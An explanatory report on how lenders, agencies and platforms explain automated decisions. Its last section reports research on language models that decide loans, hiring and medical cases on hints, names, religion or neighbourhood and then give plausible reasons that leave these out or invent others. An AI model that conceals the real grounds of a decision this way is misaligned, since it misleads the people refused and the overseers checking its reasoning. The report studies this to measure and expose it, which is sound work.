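There is a good argument for splitting the penalty, since crediting each factor with the full 4 in the first situation would attribute 8 to a penalty of 4. Shanklin and colleagues accept this but point out that it justifies the ranking only if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of the score difference. The US rules don't require that reading. Notices under those rules are also meant to help people find errors and improve their applications, which favours the factors whose correction would help most.

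### Large weights that don't affect the decision

Both methods usually explain a score, and a factor can raise a score a lot without affecting the decision. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose probability of default is above 15%. An applicant might score 60%, with missed payments accounting for 30 percentage points. Without the missed payments, the applicant would score 30% and still be refused. In the constructed example from Fernández-Loría and colleagues described earlier, A₃ had the largest weight but could never change the decision.

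One possible remedy is to calculate Shapley values for the decision itself, counting it as 1 if the system acts and 0 if it doesn't. When Fernández-Loría and colleagues did this, A₃'s weight fell to 0, as it should. But another of their examples produces the opposite error:

score = A₁ + A₂ − 2·A₁·A₂ − A₁·A₃ − A₂·A₃ + 3·A₁·A₂·A₃

With all three factors present, the score is 1 and the system acts. Removing any one of them brings the score to 0 and reverses the decision. Yet the factors' weights for this decision are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. A₃ gets a weight of 0 because adding it turns the decision on in some orders and off in others, and these effects cancel out in the average.

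The formula is artificial, but the researchers found a related problem in the Lending Club loans. Two refused applicants had the same most important factors according to SHAP. The researchers searched for every minimal set of factors that would reverse each refusal if changed to average values. They found six sets for one applicant and 15 for the other, and the only set both applicants shared was a smaller loan.

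### From data fields to reasons

Credit models often include several fields that measure nearly the same thing, such as the number of overdue accounts and the amount overdue. Refusal notices use broader reasons like "delinquency", so the lender has to group the fields under those reasons. Sudjianto and Burakov warn that adding up the Shapley values of the fields in a group doesn't generally give the same answer as treating the group as one factor from the start.

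Suppose a model adds 6 points if an applicant has a high card balance, high card use and many inquiries, and nothing if any of the three is missing. If the lender divides the points equally among the three fields, each gets 2, so the two card fields total 4. If it treats card debt as a single factor, card debt and inquiries get 3 each. Now suppose the applicant also has a delinquency that adds 3.5 points. The second method makes delinquency the main reason, while the first makes it card debt, simply because the lender stores card debt in two fields.

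The difference can be small in practice. For the second refused applicant in the illustration by Nair and colleagues, the three delinquency fields add up to 4.55 when calculated separately, and the group gets 4.48 when calculated as one factor. Credit history is a single field in both calculations, but it rises from 1.57 to 1.79 because the fields around it have merged. Delinquency ranks first and credit history second in both calculations.

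Leaving the fields ungrouped would matter more for this applicant. The two largest are the number of overdue accounts, at 1.85, and the amount overdue, at 1.71, so a notice with two reasons would list late payment twice and leave out credit history.

Grouping also avoids comparisons with people who couldn't exist. Card use is the balance divided by the limit, so changing only one of these three numbers produces an impossible record, and the model's score for it means little. But grouping is less precise. Sudjianto and Burakov note that when "card debt" is the main reason, the group's value doesn't show whether the balance was too high or the limit too low.

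### How much the rankings vary

SHAP and LIME both rely on random samples, so the same software can rank the factors differently when it explains the same result twice. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP five times for each person, using the same model but a new comparison group of 100 people each time. On a large credit dataset, with one type of neural network, the top factor differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. A better way of choosing the comparison group reduced this to 32.0%.

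The leading factor was more stable with the same type of network on two smaller datasets, one about German loans and one about diabetes, where it kept first place in 96–97% of runs. The values moved little even where the rankings changed a lot. When several factors have nearly equal values, a small random change is enough to swap their ranks, even if the model makes its prediction with very high confidence.

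Lenders could reduce the problem by running SHAP several times and checking whether the order holds, but this can be slow. In one of the slower set-ups that Hwang and colleagues tested, explaining the results for 9,000 people took about 24 hours on one processor, or roughly ten seconds per person. A stable ranking can also be wrong. When they replaced the random sample with a few summary profiles, a common shortcut, runs agreed much more closely, but on the large credit dataset the top three factors often differed from those SHAP produced with the full training data as the comparison group.

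Patel found much less variation between runs. On a scale where 1 means an identical order, the typical agreement was 0.997 for SHAP and 0.944 for LIME, and the top three factors usually stayed the same. The individual values were less stable. Patel replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of one of three equally wide age bands, without retraining the model. This changed the predicted income class for about 6% of people. For 94%, the class stayed the same but age's SHAP value shifted by more than random variation would normally explain. That shift would have been visible in a chart with numbers but not in a list of the top three factors.

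Rankings also change when a lender replaces its model. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared models trained on Taiwanese credit card data and found that the strongest and weakest factors tended to keep their ranks, while the ranks of those in between varied considerably. The first reason in a refusal notice is therefore more likely to stay the same under a new model than the third or fourth.

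Different methods disagree more than repeated runs of one method usually do. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that several versions of SHAP produced the same ten leading factors on the German loan data, but LIME shared only six of them. An older comparison by Krishna and colleagues covered six methods and four tasks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) reports that the typical rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

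### When disagreement is acceptable

The usual defence is that the methods answer different questions. Sarpong and Commey trace disagreements to choices that users rarely see, such as what it means for a factor to be absent, which reference to use and which altered cases count as nearby. They argue that asking which of two methods is correct usually makes no sense without specifying these choices. Disagreement points to a fault only if both methods use the same choices.

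This defence works well for Maria's card balances. LIME gives them a weight of zero because a small change wouldn't affect her score, and their Shapley value of 4 points reflects how she differs from a typical approved applicant. Both are true, and both are useful to her. The defence also works for Omar's three comparisons, as long as he knows which one his lender used.

Differences between comparison groups justify little of the variation between repeated runs. Strictly speaking, each new sample of 100 people is a slightly different comparison group, so each run answers a slightly different question. But nobody had a reason to choose one sample over another, and if the main reason given to an applicant depends on which sample was drawn, the applicant has learned little about the decision.

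The defence can also fail because only one of the questions suits the purpose. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes part of the disagreement to how methods handle factors that tend to move together. Suppose a model uses only income, and its applicants' rent always rises exactly in line with their income. Some methods fill in a missing value from the reference profile regardless of the other values, and these give rent a weight of zero. Others fill in whatever value usually goes with the known ones. Because rent predicts income perfectly here, these methods split the credit equally between the two.

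The second answer is reasonable for someone who wants to know which data would help predict the score. It is false as a reason for a refusal, because the model never used rent. Shanklin and colleagues quote the official US interpretation, under which the reasons must relate to the factors "actually considered or scored".

Finally, the defence depends on the applicant being told whom the lender compared them with, which letters tend to leave out. If Omar reads only "Your main reason was recent credit inquiries", he can't tell that the lender compared him with someone it had only just approved. The lender could instead write "Compared with people we only just approved, you had more recent credit inquiries", which is hardly longer. It should also choose the comparison before it sees the rankings, since otherwise it could calculate several and send the applicant whichever ranking it preferred.

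## Reason menus, templates and missing steps

Even when a lender has ranked the factors correctly, its letter can omit a true reason. This can happen even if the model is simple enough to work out by hand. The list of available reasons may not include the true one, the field may be too short for it, or it may come from a stage that the explanation doesn't cover. The last of these happened to Maria, because the rule about new jobs was outside the model.

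### A menu without the true reason

Suppose a student lender uses a scorecard, a model that adds up points for each factor, and refuses anyone with fewer than 100 points. Dana applies and gets 85. She lost 25 points because many former students of her college have defaulted on their loans, and 10 because of her income. The employee preparing her notice opens a menu that lists income, debts and credit history but not colleges, and selects "income". Her income did count against her, but even the highest income would only have brought her to 95 points. She doesn't learn that her college counted, so she can't object or look for a lender that ignores it.

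Something similar allegedly happened at Earnest Operations, a US company that makes and refinances student loans. In July 2025 it agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle a case brought by the Massachusetts Attorney General, which also alleged discrimination and a failure to test its models. Earnest denied the allegations and admitted no violation, and no court ruled on them. The details come from the settlement document, the Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*.

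Earnest's process generally had three stages. The first two included "knockout rules", which automatically declined anyone who failed a set requirement. Until June 2023, one of these rules rejected all applicants who had neither US citizenship nor a green card (a permanent residence permit). Models also scored the applicants. The first model for refinancing was a scorecard whose variables and weights were chosen by people, so it was not hard to explain. Until September 2017, the scorecard included the "cohort default rate", the average rate of loan defaults among a college's former students.

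Employees who declined an application manually had to choose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu that programmers had hard-coded into the company's database. At various times, the menu lacked some of the educational variables that the models used, such as the cohort default rate, the college's rank and the type of degree, as well as many other reasons. When the true reason wasn't on the menu, employees picked a different one that was.

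The Attorney General also alleged that the cohort default rate made the model more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones. Applicants whose notices omitted the rate would have had little reason to suspect this. The settlement document doesn't specify which variables were missing when, or how many notices were wrong, so the number of people affected is unknown. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office said in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) that the inaccurate notices had kept applicants from understanding their own creditworthiness.

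Earnest also used a model to generate the reasons, but this sometimes failed to produce a specific one. The application then went to an employee, who had to work out why the model had declined it without any insight into how it had reached that decision. Employees in this position can search the applicant's file for something a lender might object to, but they will tend to find a plausible reason whether or not it is the true one.

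Some decisions left no record to check a notice against. Until 2018, underwriters could in practice override the model's recommendation, and the company had no set way to record how they made these exceptions. A single manual adjustment could move an application across the approval threshold. If the underwriter didn't write down the reason, nobody could later check whether the notice had stated it.

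A menu keeps the wording consistent and stops employees from inventing vague reasons. But when a lender adds a variable to its model, it also has to add a matching reason to the menu, and different people often do these two jobs. The settlement requires Earnest to have methods for validating every reason on every notice, which should reveal when a matching reason is missing.

Adding "other" to the menu means employees don't have to choose a false reason, but it doesn't supply the true one. Staff at Foodinho, an Italian food delivery company in the Glovo group, had to select a reason whenever they disabled a rider's account. In October 2022, a rider died after a road accident during a delivery in Florence. The menu had no entry for death, so staff chose "other", according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), a decision by Italy's data protection authority.

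The same system did list "bad rating" and "many reassignments" as possible reasons for blocking a rider, although the company said it never used either in Italy. Glovo's Spanish parent company supplied one standard platform to the whole group, so the list wasn't tailored to Italy and lacked a reason that Italian staff needed.

After an employee disabled the dead rider's account, the system automatically sent him a message about the deactivation. Foodinho told Garante Privacy that the message was a mistake, since he hadn't broken any of its terms, and that it had no standard text for such a situation. Eurofound (2024), an EU agency that studies working conditions, reports that the authority fined Foodinho €5 million for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 couriers. The company's use of standardised messages when it deactivated or blocked accounts was one of several practices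 at issue.

### Reasons that don't fit the field

Caseworkers at the Swedish Public Employment Service have written reasons that were too long for the systems in which they record and issue decisions. This problem is unrelated to the statistical tool that assessed jobseekers for Prepare and Match.

Sweden's Parliamentary Ombudsman (JO) criticised these systems in two decisions on 25 June 2026. The case in JO's *Arbetsförmedlingen får allvarligt kritik* (2026) began in April 2025, when the agency withdrew a man's place in a different labour-market programme, the job and development guarantee. The decision's field for reasons held 1,500 characters, which wasn't enough, so the agency put the reasons in a separate document and the field contained only the words "Sent separately".

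The agency mailed the decision and the reasons together, but the letter came back a few days later and nobody followed it up. The man learned of the decision a month after it was made, and only because he contacted the agency. The agency then emailed him both documents, although it told him it didn't consider email secure. It also sent the decision to his digital mailbox, but without the reasons, because that file was too large.

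JO found the agency's reasons for withdrawing the man's place clear, but he still came close to never learning them. The words "Sent separately" made this more likely. JO pointed out that they can suggest another letter is on its way, so a person may not react if the reasons are missing by mistake.

The limits in the agency's systems range from 400 to 2,000 characters. A caseworker with 400 characters has about 60 words to set out the rules that applied and the facts that decided the case. The system that held this man's case had a 400-character limit until 2024. JO didn't examine whether caseworkers also shortened their reasons to fit. Shortened reasons would be harder for a recipient to notice than a missing document, because the letter would look complete.

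The agency considers the limits unacceptable but has been slow to remove them. JO had already criticised them in 2018 and 2021, and noted in 2021 that the agency had given the same explanation for almost ten years. The agency promised at the time that its new system would have no limit, but that system has one too. The agency now plans only to consider raising the limits where it sees a need.

The second decision, JO's *Arbetsförmedlingen får mycket allvarlig kritik för myndighetens arbetssätt* (2026), concerns the agency's practice of producing two versions of the same decision, which had gone on for at least 25 years. In its older system, the agency files only one version and sends the other to the person concerned. The two can differ in what they include about conditions, payments and the legal rules applied, and the agency can't easily retrieve the version it sent.

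The newer system was supposed to produce only one version. But when the agency reviews a type of subsidised employment called a new start job, the automatic document is so deficient that staff write another by hand, and the agency sends out both. One might give a new end date while the other states that the employer no longer gets the subsidy, and the automatic version doesn't always contain the full reasons. The agency regarded the handwritten version as the official decision because it was complete. JO disagreed, saying that the official decision is whichever document the agency sends first. In these cases that is the automatic one, even when it lacks the full reasons.

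Even the facts shown in a decision could change afterwards. When staff printed an old decision, the software could replace the person's earlier address with their current one. The agency acknowledged that an address can determine the outcome in some cases. The new printout could then show a decision that didn't follow from the facts on the page, even though it had followed from the facts at the time.

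The duplicate versions also misled the Ombudsman, who had several times assessed what jobseekers were told about their payments. The agency had supplied its internal versions, which contained different information from the letters it had sent. The Ombudsman concluded that the agency was adapting its work to its systems instead of designing the systems around the law. The agency planned to stop producing two versions in the newer system by the end of January 2026, but it couldn't say when it would do so in the older one.

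### Showing one reason out of several

Outsiders usually find it hard to prove that an organisation has left out a true reason, because only the organisation knows what the reason was. For *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues got around this by buying advertisements on Facebook. They chose the criteria for who should see each ad, then compared these with the explanation Facebook gave under "Why am I seeing this?"

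The researchers had 35 volunteers install a browser extension that collected the ads they saw and the explanations for them. They ran 135 campaigns aimed at these volunteers, 96 of which reached at least one of them. In 79 experiments they used two or three criteria that the recipient had to meet together. Facebook never showed more than one of them as a definite reason. Its choice followed a pattern:

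| Criteria the researchers chose | What the explanation showed |
|---|---|
| Two of the same type, such as two interests | The more common one |
| An interest and a demographic trait | The demographic trait |
| An interest and a list of contact details | The interest |
| A behaviour and a list of contact details | The contact list |
| No location | The person's current location, as a possible further reason |

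Showing only one reason is defensible, since most people don't want to read a long list, but the most common criterion is usually the least informative. In one experiment, researchers targeted people interested in both video games, an interest Facebook attributed to 915 million users, and photography, which it attributed to 659 million. The explanation mentioned video games. An advertiser could apparently hide a sensitive criterion by adding one that nearly everybody meets, such as using Facebook on a mobile device.

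Unlike the other faults, which left out a reason, the mention of location added one. Andreou and colleagues set no location in 65 experiments, yet every explanation suggested that the advertiser might want to reach people living in or near a particular place. They call this misleading rather than incorrect, because Facebook introduced it with the words "There may be other reasons". They didn't think Facebook was doing it on purpose.

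The volunteers were mostly colleagues and relatives of the researchers, so the study can't show how often ordinary users received incomplete explanations. It does show that Facebook left out criteria it had on record, since the researchers had entered those criteria into its system. Facebook's rules for choosing among types of criteria are less certain, because some combinations appeared in only a few experiments.

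### Stages the explanation doesn't cover

Even a complete list of the advertiser's criteria wouldn't have fully explained why someone saw an ad. Facebook first inferred the person's interests and other traits from their data, the advertiser then chose an audience, and an automated auction decided which of the competing ads to show. The explanations that Andreou and colleagues tested covered the advertiser's choice of audience but not the auction.

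This omission has become more important as Meta, Facebook's parent company, has given its software a larger role in choosing the audience. Advertisers who use its Advantage+ tool no longer need to specify interests or demographic traits, because the software looks for suitable people itself, using data such as their browsing and past purchases. If an advertiser asks only for adults in the United States, an explanation that repeats this describes the advertiser's request accurately but leaves out why the software picked this particular adult.

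Meta has tried to cover the missing stage. In *Increasing Our Ads Transparency*, Pavón (2023), its privacy director for advertising, announced that the explanations would include topics summarising how a person's activity "may inform" the machine learning models that select ads. Meta later extended this to Instagram, most recently to its Reels videos in April 2025. The topics do concern the missing stage, but "may inform" leaves open whether the activity affected the ad in question.

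Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why am I Still Seeing This*, collected 3,868 Facebook ads from 201 people in early 2024. They examined ads for local services and events, where one would expect the explanation to mention a local area or something the person had done. For 67% of these ads, the explanation listed only generic criteria such as age, language and living in the United States. The researchers couldn't tell which advertisers had used Advantage+, so they describe its use as one likely cause.

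Generic explanations also gave people no setting to change. Some participants had asked Facebook to show them fewer ads about parenting or body weight, but the researchers found no significant drop in such ads. A week later, most explanations for ads on these topics were still generic, so participants couldn't learn from them why their request hadn't worked.

Ad explanations were better in Germany, where Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues (2026), in *A Year Under the DSA*, examined 48,511 of them from four platforms, collected up to March 2025. The EU's Digital Services Act now requires platforms to disclose the main parameters used to decide who sees each ad. Facebook's and Instagram's explanations were relatively consistent and detailed, while YouTube's were mostly generic and left out some of the criteria the researchers had set in their own test campaigns. X, formerly Twitter, sometimes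 stated only that the reason was not available.

The platforms still did little to separate the advertiser's choices from their own. Facebook and Instagram mostly drew this distinction only for ads based on interests, and YouTube and X didn't draw it at all. In their public ad archives, the platforms attribute every criterion to the advertiser, but Benzaamia and colleagues showed with test campaigns that the platforms' own systems had added some of them.

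An ad usually matters much less than a loan or a place in a jobs programme, but explanations of loan and jobs programme decisions can have the same gap. Some of the Swedish letters described the jobseeker but left out the agency's thresholds, a stage of the decision that the agency controlled.

### A signature on an automated decision

An explanation can also overstate a person's role in a decision. A caseworker signed the Swedish letters, so a reader would probably assume that the caseworker had weighed the facts and chosen the reasons, but software had chosen the reasons.

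The signature wasn't false, because the caseworker formally made the decision. But a jobseeker who trusted it might have spent the conversation trying to persuade someone who, in practice, couldn't overrule the tool's rejection.

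## Language models explaining their own decisions

Menus and short text fields can stop staff from giving the true reason for a decision. A language model doesn't have these limits, so it can write out the true reason in full, but it can just as easily write a convincing reason that played no part in the decision.

### Where the stated reasons come from

A language model writes by repeatedly calculating which piece of text should come next. Suppose a lender asks one to assess an application and, after billions of arithmetic operations, it answers "decline". If the lender then asks why, the model has no readable log of those operations to consult. It runs the same kind of calculation again, with the application, the word "decline" and the question as input, and produces text that fits them.

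The explanation is therefore a second output. It may well be accurate, since the same model produces it from the same application, but nothing guarantees this. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking a model for an explanation can even change its decision.

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The model uses this text as input for its answer, so the reasoning can influence the decision. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how much it does by inserting mistakes into the reasoning or paraphrasing it and checking whether the answer changed. The models relied heavily on the reasoning on some tasks and mostly ignored it on others.

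A justification that a model writes after its answer can't have influenced that answer, although it may still describe the grounds correctly.

A language model can also explain a decision that another model made. A lender might use a scoring model to refuse an applicant, SHAP to calculate how much each input contributed to the score, and a language model to turn those numbers into a letter. Anyone who has the numbers can check the letter against them, but nobody has such numbers for checking a language model's account of its own decision.

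### Changing one factor and reading the reasons

Researchers test a language model's explanation of its decision by changing one factor, then checking whether the decision changes and whether the stated reasons mention that factor.

Suppose an employer uses a language model to screen applications for an accounting job. A tester gives the model two invented applications that are identical except for the applicant's name, which is Daniel Hughes on one and Danielle Hughes on the other. The model's answer to the same application may vary, so the tester runs each one 100 times.

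| | Daniel | Danielle |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations to interview | 60 | 80 |
| Explanations that mention experience | 95 | 96 |
| Explanations that mention name or gender | 0 | 0 |

Only the name differs, so it accounts for the 20 extra invitations unless they are due to chance, which the tester can check by running Daniel's application another 100 times. Yet anyone who read all 200 explanations would conclude that the name didn't matter.

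The test is less informative about any single refusal. The model refused Daniel 40 times and Danielle 20 times, so it would probably have made about half of Daniel's refusals under either name, but the tester can't tell which ones.

The test can also miss a factor, as can testing credit factors one at a time. If a man's name and an employment gap are each enough for a refusal, and Daniel has both, he will still be refused when only his name is changed, so the test will miss the effect of his name. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) describes the same problem in language models' explanations of denied requests.

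*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) reports a real test much like the one with Daniel and Danielle. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was more qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Most of the explanations cited the candidates' ages, traits and skills, and none mentioned gender.

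Matton and colleagues then extended the test to every concept in a question. A second language model lists the concepts, such as age or wealth, and rewrites the question with one of them changed or removed. For each concept, the researchers estimate how much changing it shifts the answers and how often the explanations cite it as an influence. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two. It is 1 if the explanations cite concepts in proportion to their influence and 0 if citation and influence are unrelated.

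| Model | Social bias questions | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

Each score is based on only 30 questions, and the margins of error overlap, so the order of the models could easily be wrong.

One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the model has to say which of them is generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this was undetermined, and its explanations cited the ambiguity of what the men were doing. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, which left the question just as ambiguous, GPT-4o often chose the man asking for help. The mention of wealth had made it more cautious, probably because of its safety training. Its explanations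 left this influence out, even though it was not discreditable.

### Hints that models used but did not mention

The bake sale question comes from a set that Turpin and colleagues adapted for a 2023 study, one of the first of this problem. Each question asked a model to choose between two people without enough evidence. The researchers added a weak detail about each person to make either choice slightly easier to defend. Matton and colleagues report that models could then make a stereotyped choice and use the detail to justify it. In other tests, Turpin and colleagues added a cue to a particular answer, for example by putting the correct option in the same position in every worked example. The models chose that answer more often, but their reasoning didn't mention the cue.

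Chen and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. They added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions, such as someone's opinion or an answer in the question's metadata, and checked whether the models acknowledged the hint when it had influenced their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026).

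Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so low rates aren't inevitable. The rates also depend on how researchers define acknowledgement. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

A keyword search found acknowledgements of hints in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. The search is a crude measure because it can count texts that mention a hint without disclosing that the model followed it. Still, a gap this large would matter to an applicant, who would normally receive only the final answer.

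### Hiring, lending and medical decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models real résumés with names that signalled race and gender, and instructed them not to discriminate. In simple tests, interview rates differed little between groups. When they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

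The researchers searched the stated reasons for mentions of race or gender and found none. With Claude Sonnet 4, they looked specifically at the 63 résumés where the decision changed when the candidate's race or gender did. The model's reasoning didn't acknowledge either factor in any of these cases.

Karvonen and Marks have good evidence that the gaps come from the race and gender a name suggests, rather than from other ways that changing a name alters the text. They studied four open models whose internal calculations they could edit. Neutralising the internal signals associated with race and gender reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points, and usually to less than 1.

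Testers usually look only for factors they already suspect. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) instead used a language model to propose factors, add each one to real or synthetic applications, and then remove it. They tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. They counted a factor as unmentioned if the model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where that factor changed the decision.

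Several models favoured women or minority applicants without giving this as a reason. More surprisingly, signs of good English also raised loan approvals by 2 to 5 percentage points in three models, and a formal tone raised them by 3 to 4 points in two.

Claude Sonnet 4 approved one loan application and rejected another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It called the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern in the rejection, but said in the approval that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Belonging to a minority religion raised approvals by 3.7 points overall, and the model cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where religion changed the decision. A rejected applicant would have tried to reduce their debts, although the model accepted the same debts in the other application.

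These effects are modest. A difference of 3.7 points is a net change in about one decision in 27, so religion probably made no difference to most applicants. The automatic edits could also have changed something else in the application, although the researchers discarded 42% of the proposed factors for reasons like this.

The study also defines mentioning a factor generously, counting it as mentioned even if the model dismisses it as irrelevant. Grok 4.1 Fast had few unmentioned factors partly because it often commented on applicants' backgrounds, in some loan cases to say that they were "irrelevant to financial underwriting". If such a factor did change the decision, the explanation would be false, which is worse than leaving the factor out, but the test would still classify the factor as mentioned.

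A model can also give a reason that has no basis in the application. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models 8,373 real mortgage applications that lenders had refused. Each application appeared twice with the same finances, once in its actual neighbourhood, where many residents belonged to a minority group, and once in a mostly white neighbourhood with a similar relative income. The models had to approve or deny each application and justify any denial with codes from a standard list of nine.

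A model adapted for finance cited credit history when denying applications, although the prompts contained no credit information. Among applications it denied regardless of neighbourhood, it cited credit history in 52.6% of denials when the application came from a majority-Black neighbourhood in Georgia and in 45.9% when the same application came from a white neighbourhood. Even if the model treated the missing credit record as a problem, that can't explain the difference, because the record was missing in both cases.

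Another model, Mistral 7B, denied the two versions at almost the same rate but gave different reasons for the denials. It gave "other" as a reason in 51.3% of denials for applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, compared with 7.7% for the same applications with white neighbourhoods. This is partly because the list of reasons has no code for the neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood did influence a denial, "other" may have been both the most accurate code available and the least useful to the applicant.

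Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood didn't reliably help. With that instruction, Llama 3.1 8B cited credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods, which it hadn't done without the instruction. Agarwal and colleagues didn't use the prompt format that the models were trained on, which may have weakened the instructions. Lenders are also more likely to use larger models than the ones tested.

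The medical evidence is more limited. One of the exam questions that Matton and colleagues used describes a 19-year-old who collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival at hospital influenced Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choice of treatment more than any other factor, but the model's explanations never mentioned it and always cited her vital signs, which had much less effect. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports that Afolabi and colleagues removed steps one at a time from models' written clinical reasoning and found that only about 10% of the steps affected the answer. This probably understates how much the reasoning mattered, because removing one step may change nothing if another step makes the same point.

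### How much the written reasons still reveal

Written reasoning should be more reliable when a model needs it to reach the answer. A model that calculates a benefit payment in several stages may have to write down each subtotal and use it in the next stage, so a wrong subtotal would lead to a wrong payment. Karvonen and Marks suggest that screening résumés is different, because a model can decide without writing out any steps and then easily produce a plausible justification.

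Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that leaving out a hint doesn't prove that a model's reasoning text is unfaithful. A short text can't describe all of a computation spread across a whole network, so it may be incomplete without being false. When they replaced each reasoning text that had failed the hint test with three dots, the answer changed more than 20% of the time in many of their settings. In those cases, the text had contributed to the answer even though it didn't mention the hint.

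The researchers also had models answer the same question many times. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 reasoning texts would mention it rose to nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the two others. Extra attempts barely raised the chance when the hint was in metadata or a visual pattern.

This is a fair objection to calling such models deceptive, but it does little to help an applicant, who gets one explanation and not 16. Someone who asks why they were refused needs the decisive reason, and an explanation that omits it is inadequate whether the cause is brevity or deception.

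Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) make the strongest argument for self-explanations in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They wanted to avoid artificial hints, which affect the newest models less and less, so they tested whether a model's explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. A second model sees the first model's answer about, say, one patient, and predicts its answer about another patient who differs in one or two details. It predicts once without the explanation and once with it.

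gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 80% removes 10 of the 30 percentage points of error, which is a gain of 33%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. The explanations therefore contained information about how the models decided.

Much of this information didn't depend on the model having special knowledge of itself, although such knowledge seems to add something. When the researchers replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and by 1.7 to 3 points for the other families.

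Some explanations were also much worse than the average. Between 5% and 15% were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

Larger models don't consistently give more faithful explanations. Lanham and colleagues found that faithfulness fell as models got larger on most of their tasks. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to edit a text so that their own answer to it would change, and each doubling in model size was associated with a 12-point higher success rate. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations improved with size in one family of open models but saw no clear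 trend among commercial ones.

### Putting another model's factors into words

A language model that explains another model's decision has a simpler job, since it only has to describe numbers it is given. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested how well five language models do this. They trained separate models to make predictions about credit, employment and education, and chose 100 people with unfavourable results from each of four datasets. Each language model received a person's details, the threshold and the three factors with the largest SHAP values, and wrote an explanation. Another model then extracted the claims from each explanation so that the researchers could compare them with the original numbers, as *How good is my story?* (2024) had done.

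| Model | Correct values | Correct direction | Correct rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

A factor's direction is whether it helped the person or counted against them. With three factors per text, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got a direction wrong in at most about 4% of its texts. GPT-4o mini got one wrong in at least 29%, which would be a serious problem in refusal letters.

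Most of the errors in direction were what the researchers call plausible falsehoods, usually a factor in the person's favour presented as a reason for the refusal. In the employment data, having one to five years of experience always counted in a person's favour. GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, apparently because people generally expect more experience to be better. Since more women than men had experience in this range, it gave the correct direction of the most important factor for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. Hiding gender from the model wouldn't fix this, because the error comes from the years of experience.

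Models also invented reasons when the factors didn't seem to justify the result. The education model assigned students to remedial classes if their predicted risk of failing was above 10%. With a threshold this low, a student could be assigned even if all three main factors were favourable, as happened to a third of the students in the sample. An accurate explanation would have included the favourable factors and the low threshold. Two of the Mistral models instead presented favourable factors as risks, for example by telling students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past".

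Some texts added a factor that the predictive model had never used. The prompt stated that students' health had played no part in the prediction, but telling GPT-4o mini that a student's health was bad still raised the share of its texts mentioning health from 2% to 44%. Nearly half of its mentions presented health as affecting the result.

Restricting the prompt isn't enough to prevent such errors. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, gave a very small language model only the leading factors behind a credit score and told it not to use numbers or jargon. In one case they checked, the model said three of the four main factors had raised the applicant's risk when they had lowered it. A single case can't establish an error rate, but it shows why someone has to check the model's text.

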